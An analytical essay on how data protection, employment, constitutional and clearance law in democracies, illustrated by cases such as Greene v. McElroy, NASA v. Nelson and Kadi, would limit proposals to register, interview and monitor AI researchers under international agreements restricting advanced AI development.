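# Privacy and labor-rights limits on monitoring AI researchers in democracies

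## Proposals to monitor AI researchers and the legal tests they meet

AI governance researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. States would be unlikely to sign one unless they could verify that the others were complying. Most drafts focus this verification on computer chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories. Under several drafts, governments or international inspectors would also list the researchers and engineers who build advanced AI, keep track of where they work, question them and, in some versions, monitor their location.

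No government has adopted any of these drafts. A democracy that did would face legal limits created for other purposes: data protection law, employment law, the right to silence, the right to leave one's country, and bans on discrimination. Most of the researchers it would monitor work for frontier AI companies, private firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models, and a government has less power over their staff than over its own.

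### Interviews, office visits and monitored laptops

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early and mild proposal, lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and hidden data centers. None of the ten tracks individuals, but two proposals in the paper involve staff. Governments would reward and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors visiting an AI developer would hold semi-structured interviews (set topics, with room for follow-up questions) in which key employees could raise security concerns.

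*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers the human side of verification in more detail. It considers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to give some assurance even if the others fail. Three of the layers rely on hardware. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews of personnel, and ordinary intelligence work by national agencies, which all rely on the difficulty of getting hundreds of people to keep a secret.

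The interviews would catch violators through inconsistencies, since colluding employees would have to tell the same lies convincingly. The interviews could also leak trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow scope that both sides accept beforehand. They note that better lie detection would make interviews much more robust, but say they "are not recommending the development of such technology" because of its potential for abuse.

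The proposed whistleblower program would require the company to send relevant employees from time to time to a building near its offices that the inspecting side controls. They would report in person because a state that is cheating may be monitoring their phones and computers. Every visit would last equally long so that nobody who talks stands out. Inside, employees could look at their employer's declarations about their own work and report anything false. Inspectors would confirm that the right people had come by checking publication records and social media, and by testing whether visitors know what their job titles imply. Although the program is meant to protect people who volunteer information, attendance would be compulsory for everyone on the list, and the program could not start without something close to a personnel declaration, which lists named people and their roles.

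*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the newest catalog of proposals, goes further than earlier ones on almost every point. It sets out 28 mechanisms for policing a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Organizations and individuals with a significant risk of doing banned work would declare themselves. Inspectors would interview high-risk researchers and oversee monitoring software on their work devices. Where the software seemed too easy to evade, researchers might have to work in secured rooms without personal phones. The list also includes sting operations and research into lie detection. Scher argues that lie detection could add a layer of screening because even weak or unreliable signals can prompt further investigation.

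That is a poor argument for screening thousands of people who have mostly done nothing wrong. In the standard example, from the US National Research Council's 2003 review of the polygraph, a test tuned to catch eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people, and "further investigation" would fall almost entirely on them. Scher does warn that the mechanisms could be used for political repression and surveillance overreach if governments built them without safeguards, and prefers automated checks that bring in a human reviewer only when needed.

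In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues list restrictions on location, travel and contact among the possible controls on personnel, with the Manhattan Project as precedent. They are doubtful about nearly all of these restrictions and would rather focus on chips. They argue that extreme limits on personal liberty are politically difficult in liberal countries. Monitoring all the relevant people is probably infeasible anyway, because a state can show what a known team is doing but can hardly show that no other team exists. A file with the homes and workplaces of key staff would also be valuable to foreign spies.

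Some proposals would monitor researchers because monitoring chips can miss algorithmic research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed less computing power than eight high-end chips supply, which is too little to detect reliably. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. On historical trends, it falls about threefold a year, so after five years inspectors would have to monitor clusters about 240 times smaller. Chip monitoring suits an agreement that caps the size of training runs, but there is a much stronger reason to monitor researchers under an agreement that bans research. The legal case for monitoring them depends heavily on which kind of agreement a country has signed.

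### Article IX, with and without "whereabouts"

The most explicit proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to stop the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The first version of its draft agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a reworked version from November 2025. Both versions would ban research that leads toward superintelligence, and Article IX of each covers how to verify compliance with the ban.

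The book's version proposes three measures. A new international agency would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or who now work in "adjacent areas." Those people's "employment status and whereabouts" would be monitored. The agency would also place auditors inside selected organizations. The November version drops "whereabouts" but keeps employment status. It transfers the interviews and audits from the international agency to the United States and China, which would lead the agreement, and lets a researcher's home state oversee an interview "to ensure no misconduct."

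The change probably signals a gentler intent, but it has less legal effect than it appears to. Both versions introduce the three measures with the phrase "could include but are not limited to," so the deletion removes location tracking from the examples without ruling it out. The notes to the November article give no reason for the change. The new interviewers may even be worse for a researcher in Paris or Seoul, because officials of two foreign governments would replace those of an international body, and the home state's presence is optional. Article X requires the agreement's technical body to give Washington and Beijing everything it receives or generates, without filtering. Article IX, however, calls for reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, partly to protect individuals' privacy. It is hard to see how both provisions could apply to the same personnel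 file.

The November text also cites a weak precedent for monitoring people's jobs, the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists to stay in peaceful work. A scientist who applies for a grant and reports on it has agreed to the reporting, whereas Article IX would cover people who had not applied for anything, alongside penalties meant to deter. A footnote raises the possibility of extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. Existing arms-control treaties do let inspectors interview staff, though on narrower terms.

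Scher and colleagues partly concede the charge that their plan enables authoritarianism, since a government could abuse the centralized computing, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. Their main reply is that, on the present course, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and one to ten people could control it. They consider this a far greater danger to freedom than an agreement that prevents superintelligence from being built. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear publications, and that multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency could keep the new powers in check.

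The comparison will persuade someone who accepts the forecast, but a court would ask a narrower question that it leaves unanswered, namely whether this measure, applied to this person, goes further than the danger requires. A very grave danger can justify a great deal, but its gravity does not show that tracking a particular former employee would reduce it. The safeguards are also suggestions in the commentary. Article IX itself contains only the line about confidentiality and the optional presence of the home state.

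### Five thousand people or several million

The number of people these rules would cover depends on who counts as an AI researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' model announcements and papers, then rounded up to allow for firms such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little to count. Three of the six companies are Chinese, and the other three account for 2,164 of the names. Scher and colleagues believe a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to the work, and they quote an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model.

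About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, though only a small share are core technical staff. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher, surveying the same range in 2026, calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

The legality of a monitoring rule depends largely on whom it covers. A rule for 5,000 employees of about a dozen companies can work through the employers, who know their staff, have contracts with them and control what each of them can access. The government could give a reason for including each employee. Extending the rule to conference attendees would add students, professors and visitors from other fields, many of whom have never had access to a frontier system. It would also single them out for attending a meeting, which free-speech and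 association rights protect. If the rule covered a million people, the government would have almost no reason to include any particular one of them.

Article IX could fall almost anywhere on this scale. It covers people who have worked on restricted topics or who work in adjacent areas, and the agreement's technical body may revise what counts as restricted research as conditions change. An engineer could therefore come under monitoring without changing jobs because officials had reclassified a technique. European human rights law requires legal limits on private life to be clear enough for people to foresee how they will be affected, and American courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague to follow. Because Article IX also covers people who "previously worked" on restricted topics, someone who left OpenAI to teach high-school mathematics would stay on the list. The state would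 have no employer to act through, and the teacher would have no security-sensitive job to give up to avoid monitoring.

### The state as employer, regulator and treaty party

How much monitoring courts allow a government to do depends on its relationship to the researcher. It has wide latitude as an employer because it has a workplace to run. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), which concerned a state hospital's search of a psychiatrist's office, the US Supreme Court allowed public employers to conduct work-related searches without a warrant if the searches are reasonable.

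The government has to do more when it regulates private businesses. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because a hotel that refused risked punishment before any neutral person had reviewed the demand. The hotels, not their guests, brought that claim. A frontier AI company might likewise be able to resist a demand for its staff list on grounds that its staff could not raise.

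The legality of a polygraph test can depend on who requires it. The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require polygraph tests, but it exempts governments as employers and lets federal agencies test the staff of certain defense and intelligence contractors. The screening Scher proposes would thus be lawful today for some engineers but mostly unlawful for others doing similar work if a company imposed it on its own initiative.

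A state that joins a treaty makes promises to other states, but in most democracies those promises give officials no new power over private people until the legislature passes a statute. Article IX accordingly requires each party to enact or amend its laws to impose the penalties. Once the statute exists, the state again acts as a regulator. American export law already does something similar when it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export that needs a license.

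Constitutions mostly bind governments, a limit American lawyers call the state action requirement. If a private company reads its engineers' messages on company laptops, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does not apply, and the engineers have to rely on their contracts and on ordinary statutes. A frontier AI company in the United States could therefore install much of the monitoring software in these proposals without raising a constitutional question. European law restricts private employers more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds them directly, and in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) the European Court of Human Rights held Romania responsible because its courts had failed to protect an engineer whose private employer monitored his messages.

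Constitutional limits on government searches can also apply to searches that private companies carry out for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), private railroads drug-tested their crews under federal safety rules that required some tests and only permitted others. The Supreme Court treated both kinds as government searches because the government had removed legal barriers to the testing and made plain that it wanted the results. The Court then upheld the tests, even without warrants or individual suspicion, because of the danger that impaired crews pose. If an AI treaty pushed companies to monitor their researchers, that monitoring would very likely count as the government's own, but a court that took the danger from AI seriously might still approve it.

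### Proportionality and the American tests

European courts would apply a proportionality test to such a measure, asking whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it is suited to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would achieve it, and whether the harm to rights outweighs the benefit. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains this test, and the European Court of Human Rights applies a similar one when it decides whether an interference is "necessary in a democratic society."

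Monitoring measures most often fail on the third question. A 2006 EU directive made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, including location, for six months to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records would help. But it annulled the directive, largely because it covered people with no connection to any crime and set no proper limits on who could use the data.

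A register of AI researchers would probably pass the first two questions. On the third, both sides would cite the dispute about monitoring chips. A lawyer for the researchers would quote Harack and colleagues, who think monitoring hardware is both easier and more reliable than monitoring people. The government would answer that chip inspections can't detect small experiments. That answer is fairly strong if the register enforces a ban on research but weak if it enforces a cap on training runs. In either case, it justifies listing a few researchers far better than listing many.

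American courts have no single test of this kind, and how closely they examine a law depends on the right at stake. When a law regulates an occupation and touches no fundamental right or suspect classification such as race, they ask only whether the legislature could rationally have thought it useful. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law on fitting eyeglasses while allowing that it might be needless and wasteful in many cases. A European court applying proportionality would have had to ask whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. An American government that presented its register as a rule for a hazardous profession would hope for review as lenient as in *Lee Optical*.

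The government might not be able to compel the disclosures it would need for a register of AI researchers. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report the names of their major donors to the state. The Court held that forced disclosure of people's associations must be narrowly tailored, and California was collecting names from tens of thousands of charities while rarely using them in investigations. Payrolls are a weaker case of association than donor lists, and lists of conference attendees are a stronger case than payrolls. The research ban behind the register is also open to challenge, and if a court struck it down, the monitoring would have nothing to verify. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment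 bear on government classification of AI research, and identifies significant constitutional constraints.

### Why a treaty does not settle the matter

In the United States, an international agreement cannot lift the constitutional limits on monitoring. The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England, and was awaiting a court-martial. An agreement with Britain let US military courts try the dependents of servicemen without a jury. The Supreme Court upheld an order for her release because a military court could not constitutionally try her. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the president from the restraints of the Constitution. Only four justices joined that opinion, and the two others who voted for Covert did so on narrower grounds, but a majority adopted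 the principle in *Boos v. Barry* (1988).

An older case, *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), is sometimes cited against *Reid*. It let Congress use a treaty on migratory birds to legislate in a field that would otherwise have belonged to the states. That ruling concerns the division of power between the federal government and the states, which *Reid* did not change. A treaty on AI might therefore widen the subjects on which Congress can legislate without reducing individuals' constitutional rights. Foreigners outside American territory generally have no rights under the US Constitution for *Reid* to protect, so a Korean engineer whom American officials questioned in Seoul under Article IX would have to rely on Korean law.

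The European counterpart is closer to the AI proposals because it began with an international list of names. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets by regulation, without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him. It held that an international agreement cannot override the EU's constitutional principles, which include the right to know the case against you and to have a court review it. The EU put him back on its list after giving a short summary of reasons, and in 2013 the court ruled for him again because nobody had produced evidence for the allegations.

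If an AI treaty body gave a researcher's name to a European government, the researcher could make the same argument. In *Kadi*, however, the court reviewed the EU's regulation and left the Security Council's decision standing, so this protection applies only when a European act carries out the international body's decision.

Neither ruling releases a state from its treaty obligations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty, so a government that signs and then loses in court is in breach of the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections at short notice, avoids this problem by letting the inspected state take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures when it grants access. Neither version of Article IX has such a clause.

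## Security vetting of contractor scientists in the United States

The United States has vetted engineers and scientists at private companies since the Second World War, because private companies build most of its weapons. Investigators look into a person's background, contacts and finances, and the government then decides whether to grant a security clearance, which lets the person see classified information. To keep their work, clearance holders must answer questions and report their travel, much as AI researchers would have to under the proposals for monitoring them. American courts have therefore already heard many of the arguments a monitored AI researcher might make.

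### Secret evidence against an engineer

William Greene joined the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO), a Maryland company that made equipment for the armed forces, as a junior engineer in 1937 and became its general manager. In 1951 a military board revoked his clearances, and in January 1952 a review board restored his access after a hearing. In April 1953 the secretary of the Navy rejected that decision without another hearing and asked ERCO to keep Greene away from Navy work. ERCO's contract obliged it to comply, and it dismissed him because it had no other work for him. He had earned $18,000 a year. Without a clearance he could not find another job in aeronautics, and he ended up as a draftsman for an architectural firm, earning $4,400 a year.

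The allegations concerned events from 1942 to 1947. Greene had mixed with communists, who he said were his ex-wife's friends. He had visited the Soviet embassy, on sales calls according to ERCO's executives. He had also gone to a dinner held by a suspect organization, which several Supreme Court justices attended. Greene never saw the informants' reports or had a chance to question the informants, and the hearing boards had not met them. At the last hearing, in 1954, board members asked his witnesses whether his ex-wife dressed conventionally for guests and whether the house had beds without mattresses.

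In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene, eight to one, on a narrow ground. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the Defense Department could not take away Greene's job through a hearing in which he could not confront and cross-examine his accusers, unless the president or Congress had explicitly authorized such hearings. Warren found that neither had done so, because general orders about guarding secrets and congressional funding for one part of the program were not explicit authorization. He left open whether the Constitution would allow such hearings if they were authorized.

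Warren still hinted at the answer, writing that when government action seriously injures a person and depends on disputed facts, the person must see the evidence and have a chance to show that it is untrue. He also wrote that the Fifth Amendment protects the right to hold a private job and follow a chosen profession free from unreasonable government interference. Justice John Harlan agreed with the result but complained that Warren had discussed the question he claimed not to decide. Justice Tom Clark, the lone dissenter, thought the case simple. He argued that nobody has a constitutional right to military secrets, and that losing a job that depends on them does not create such a right.

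If Congress passed a law to carry out an AI treaty but did not say how researchers could contest an accusation, *Greene* would be a strong argument against an agency that chose to use secret evidence. It would not stop Congress from authorizing secret evidence in the law itself.

### The hearing procedure and the limits of review

President Dwight Eisenhower supplied the missing authorization within eight months, in *Executive Order 10865* (1960). Under the order, a department that wants to refuse or revoke a contractor employee's access must first give written reasons, as detailed as national security permits. The employee can reply under oath, appear in person with a lawyer, present evidence, and cross-examine people who made adverse statements on disputed points.

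The exceptions are wide. A department can rely on a confidential intelligence informant without producing the informant if the agency that supplied the statement certifies that exposing the informant would substantially harm the national interest. It can also use an important statement from a witness who is dead, ill or absent for another reason the department head accepts. In either case, the employee gets a summary of the statement, and only the department head can decide against them, after personally reviewing the case. Section 9 lets the department head drop the whole procedure if it is inconsistent with national security, and that judgment is conclusive. Greene could still lose his clearance today because of statements by informants he never met, but he would normally get a summary of what they said.

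The Defense Department's hearings office still decides contractors' cases under this order, and it sometimes considers minor matters. Before granting one contractor a clearance, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2006) weighed, among other things, that he had once opened an inappropriate email that caused trouble on his co-workers' computers.

Courts rarely review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a base in Washington state that refits nuclear-armed submarines, because of past convictions, his failure to disclose two of them, and a history of drinking. It then dismissed him because every job at the base was sensitive. Egan appealed to the board that reviews federal dismissals. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the job required a clearance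 and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether the denial itself was justified.

"It should be obvious that no one has a 'right' to a security clearance," Justice Harry Blackmun wrote. He reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about someone's future behavior, and that outsiders can't judge how much risk is acceptable. The decision need not depend on anything the person has done, since having close relatives in a hostile country may be enough for a denial.

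Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that *Egan* was a case about the meaning of a civil service statute, and that officials read far too much into it when they cite it, as they often do, for a presidential power that neither Congress nor the courts can check. The opinion supports Fisher, because Blackmun described the courts as deferring "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Congress could therefore give vetted AI researchers a full appeal. Three justices, dissenting in *Egan*, thought Congress had already provided otherwise. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims, and lower courts still disagree about how far that ruling applies to clearances.

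### Background checks at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Unlike Greene and Egan, the 28 people who brought *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) did not need clearances. They worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, California, which NASA owns and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) staffs and runs under contract. All 28 held posts that the government classed as non-sensitive. Many had worked there for decades, and none had ever been through a government background investigation. A 2004 presidential directive led officials to extend the standard civil service background check to contractors. Managers told the staff that anyone who had not completed it by October 2007 would lose access to the site and face dismissal.

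The employees accepted most of the questions but objected to two parts of the process. One form asked whether they had used illegal drugs in the past year and, if so, what treatment or counseling they had received. Another, sent to their references and former landlords, asked for any "adverse information" about the employee's finances, "mental or emotional stability," "general behavior or conduct," or "other matters." The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found the treatment question and the second form's open-ended questions probably unconstitutional.

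The employees relied on informational privacy, a person's interest in not having to disclose personal facts and in keeping them from being passed on. The Supreme Court had mentioned this interest in two 1977 cases, one about Richard Nixon's presidential papers and the other, *Whalen v. Roe*, about a New York database of people prescribed certain dangerous drugs. The government won both. In *Nelson*, Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six justices, assumed without deciding that the Constitution protects this interest, and held that NASA's questions would not violate it. The government had not asked the Court to reject the right altogether, and Alito thought it unwise to settle the matter without full argument.

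Alito's main reason was that the government was acting as an employer and as the proprietor of a laboratory, not using its sovereign power to regulate or license. It has "a much freer hand" with people who work for it than with citizens at large. The employees pointed out that Caltech employed them, not NASA. Alito gave this little weight because they did the same work as civil servants, at a government laboratory and with taxpayers' money. One was the lead troubleshooter for the $568 million Kepler space observatory.

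The employees also argued that the treatment question was more intrusive than necessary. NASA used the answers only in a person's favor, as a sign that someone was dealing with a drug problem, so they said it could have made answering optional. The Court replied that the government did not have to show its questions were necessary or the least restrictive available. The employees might well have lost in a European court too, but NASA would have had to explain why a voluntary question would not have been enough.

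The Privacy Act of 1974, which covered the employees' answers, lets federal agencies keep only personal records that are relevant and necessary to a lawful purpose, requires written consent for most disclosures, and makes willful violations a crime. The employees argued that its exceptions allowed too much disclosure, especially the one for "routine use," and cited a government count of 788 data breaches at 17 federal agencies over three years. Alito answered that the earlier cases had never required an absolute ban on disclosure, that none of the routine uses allowed release to the public, and that a breach is possible whenever a government stores information. He also noted that Caltech would not see any adverse information the investigators found.

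Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed that the employees should lose but thought no constitutional right to informational privacy existed. He wrote that people who want such protection can pass laws, such as the Privacy Act. Thomas added that no provision of the Constitution mentions the right. Scalia also attacked the majority for finding that a hypothetical right had not been violated without explaining what would violate it. The majority had cited the government's role, the importance of the work, the history of background checks and the protection of the Privacy Act, but had not said how much each counted. Scalia predicted that lawyers would always find a way around the ruling, perhaps because a plaintiff was a janitor or the rules on disclosure were weaker. He was right about this, and a lawyer for AI researchers could point to many differences between their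 case and this one.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, and 27 technical experts and legal scholars had filed a brief supporting the employees. According to EPIC's archive on the case, *NASA v. Nelson*, they objected that NASA was demanding health information from scientists who did unclassified work, and that agencies could write their own exceptions to the Privacy Act. They also warned that NASA's systems were vulnerable. EPIC's headline announcing the ruling was too hopeful in claiming that the Court had affirmed a right to informational privacy.

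Its warnings about security held up better. In 2012 a thief stole an unencrypted NASA laptop containing staff records, and Robert Nelson, the lead plaintiff, received a notice about the theft. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which stores the background files. They stole records on about 22 million people, including fingerprints. A trial court dismissed the victims' lawsuits in 2017, but an appeals court revived much of the case in 2019, and a $63 million settlement followed in 2022. Harack and colleagues worry that a file on key AI staff would attract foreign spies, as the files on clearance holders already have.

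### What clearance holders accept today

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out clearance holders' reporting duties in *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*. Before a private trip abroad, they must submit an itinerary, get approval and attend a security briefing. They must report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico within five business days of returning. Agencies may add stricter rules, including prohibitions. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in a note to clients, *Attention Security Managers and FSOs*, that holders must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals with whom they share "affection, personal obligation or intimate contact."

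A 2021 regulation extended the directive from officials to private contractors, who had until August 2022 to start reporting travel. According to *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, a notice from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contractor security, the change affected more than a million employees at 12,000 sites. The United States therefore already monitors the travel of a private workforce about two hundred times the size of the top AI companies' technical staff.

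A companion rule, *Security Executive Agent Directive 4*, sets the criteria for getting or keeping a clearance. The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* lists the directive's 13 guidelines, which include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, sexual behavior, alcohol, psychological conditions and outside activities. Under the whole-person concept, officials weigh the good and the bad in a person's life together, but they resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Other directives cover polygraph tests and the use of public social media posts.

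These requirements are usually defended on the grounds that scientists consent to them. Nobody has to take a cleared job, and someone who gives up a clearance no longer has to report personal foreign travel. Greene's career gives good reason to doubt that defense when one customer dominates a field, because he could leave defense work only by leaving aeronautics. A researcher who refused vetting at one frontier AI company could still move to another, or to a university. If every frontier company had to apply the same vetting, refusal would end the researcher's career in the field, and consent would be a much weaker defense.

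### When the government is neither employer nor proprietor

Frontier AI companies own their offices and computers and pay for most of their research themselves. Their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are mostly trade secrets rather than government secrets. Some companies do classified work for the government, and the staff on those contracts go through ordinary clearances, with the hearing procedure that followed *Greene* and the limited review in *Egan*. The reasoning in *Egan* does not extend to other employees, because it depends on the president's power to control the government's own information. Congress could try to extend that control by classifying certain AI research wherever it takes place, as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear weapons design, but such a law would face the constitutional objections that Mark and Scher describe.

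The government would also lack the latitude it had in *Nelson*, because it would be regulating private businesses, a role Alito contrasted with running a laboratory. A lawyer for the researchers would start with that distinction, but *Whalen* weakens the argument. New York was acting as a regulator in that case when it collected patients' names and addresses, and it won because its law kept the information confidential. If Congress required AI companies to give a US agency a list of staff and their roles, under similar confidentiality rules, I expect the government could defend the list. It would have a harder time defending open-ended questions to former landlords about an engineer's mental stability.

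A treaty would also cause problems for confidentiality. The Privacy Act binds federal agencies, not companies or foreign governments. It protects citizens, permanent residents and, to a limited extent, citizens of some allied countries, so it does not cover many researchers on work visas. Article X of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would send Beijing everything the technical body receives. A government that signed it could hardly promise the protection against disclosure that the Supreme Court relied on in both *Whalen* and *Nelson*.

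The result might also depend on where the researchers sued. As the Supreme Court noted in *Nelson*, many courts, including the Ninth Circuit, weigh the government's interest against the individual's. The Sixth Circuit protects only fundamental interests, and the appeals court in Washington, DC has expressed "grave doubts" that a constitutional right to informational privacy exists.

For now, the federal government is offering to help with vetting rather than ordering it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), from June, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships within 120 days with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting," but the memorandum does not specify whom to vet, by what criteria, or how someone could contest the result. A company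 may decline the offer, but if it accepts, its employees may be unable to refuse vetting. Japan's clearance law, by contrast, requires the employee's consent.

If an intelligence agency told a company that it had doubts about one of the company's engineers, and the company took away her access to its models, she could cite *Greene* and argue that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorized officials to damage her career with secret evidence. The government would answer that it had only given advice. It could also cite the Court's holding in *Paul v. Davis* (1976), which Scalia discussed in *Nelson*, that even defamation by officials does not by itself deprive a person of liberty. The government's answer is fairly strong if the company was free to ignore the advice. In *Greene*, ERCO was not free to ignore the Navy, and a company that feared losing federal contracts might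 not feel free either, so a court would have to examine the dealings between the agency and the company.

### California's limits on private employers

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the constitutional right to privacy, which voters added in 1972, binds private parties as well as the state. In *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), Stanford athletes challenged drug tests that a private sports association required. The California Supreme Court held that they could sue, and that a plaintiff must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of privacy. The defendant can justify the invasion with a legitimate interest, and the plaintiff can reply that a less intrusive method would have worked.

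The athletes lost, partly because they had advance notice of the tests and athletes already expect physical examinations. Employers have also done well under the same legal test. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home had hidden a camera in an office that two employees shared. The court found that this intruded on their privacy but ruled for the employer, which had aimed the surveillance at a suspected night-time intruder and never recorded them. An AI company that gave notice and vetted only the people who can copy its weights would probably win too. Its case would be weaker if it demanded travel itineraries from its whole staff.

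Ordinary statutes would probably restrict an employer more than the constitution would. Federal disability law restricts medical questions, which would limit a private employer's use of the guideline on psychological conditions. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. Since 2024 it has also barred most employers from asking applicants about past cannabis use, except for jobs that need a federal background investigation or clearance. A private AI company therefore can't freely ask some of the questions NASA asked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

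The main dispute concerns California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a policy article from the summer of 2026, explains how it applies. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization, and offer the person a copy of the report. An employer that breaks these rules can owe $10,000 in an individual lawsuit even if the employee has lost nothing.

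Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. In his view, candidates should not see the counterintelligence assessments written about them. The objection has some force, because a foreign agent who read the assessment would learn what investigators knew and perhaps how they knew it. The threat is also real. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic disclosed that people using false identities had applied for its jobs.

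But the Act already exempts investigations that an employer orders on suspicion of wrongdoing. The conflict is therefore mainly about routine screening, where most people with something adverse in their file will be innocent. They are also best placed to spot a mistaken identity or a malicious reference. Warren argued that unless Greene could answer his accusers, nobody could tell whether they were hazy, biased or lying.

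Just Security suggests two remedies. The government could keep sensitive information to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access, much as NASA kept the adverse findings from Caltech. Alternatively, Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either remedy would meet Lyons's objection, but both would leave the engineer with little to contest unless Congress replaced the rights it removed. The 1960 executive order is an obvious model, since it normally gives engineers who handle military secrets written reasons and a hearing. It is hard to see why someone working on a commercial AI model should get less.

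Companies can avoid part of the Act by investigating people themselves, and some are hiring staff to do so. According to Constantin's summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its employees. The company told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring.

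### Vetting by level of access

A proposal in Just Security would match the vetting to the harm a person could do, as the federal government does with its own posts. Companies would check most employees' immigration status and screen their names against government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, contact with those countries' agents and business ties there. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with criteria adapted from Directive 4, a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks. Each company would include this vetting in its technology control plan, the written rules on who may access controlled technology. A draft security standard from the SL5 Task Force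 also proposes graduated vetting.

Tiered vetting is the version most likely to survive in court. It answers the argument in *Hill* about less intrusive methods and would help with European proportionality, since it limits the harshest scrutiny to a small group. But the size of the top tier depends on how a company arranges access. If several hundred researchers can copy the weights because that is convenient, all of them will have to disclose their finances. Restricting access first would leave fewer people to investigate, and a court could fairly ask why a company had not done so.

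Graduated vetting would do less for an international agreement. Investigators look for people who might betray their employer or country because of debt, divided loyalty or pressure on relatives abroad, whereas a treaty inspector wants to know whether the employer or country is itself cheating. An engineer with clean finances and no foreign contacts could pass every check and then carry out forbidden research at the company's request. Vetting could also make an inspector's work harder. Baker and colleagues rely on employees who are willing to report their company to outsiders, and a program that treats foreign contacts as a warning sign would tend to screen out some of them.

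## The deemed export rule and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

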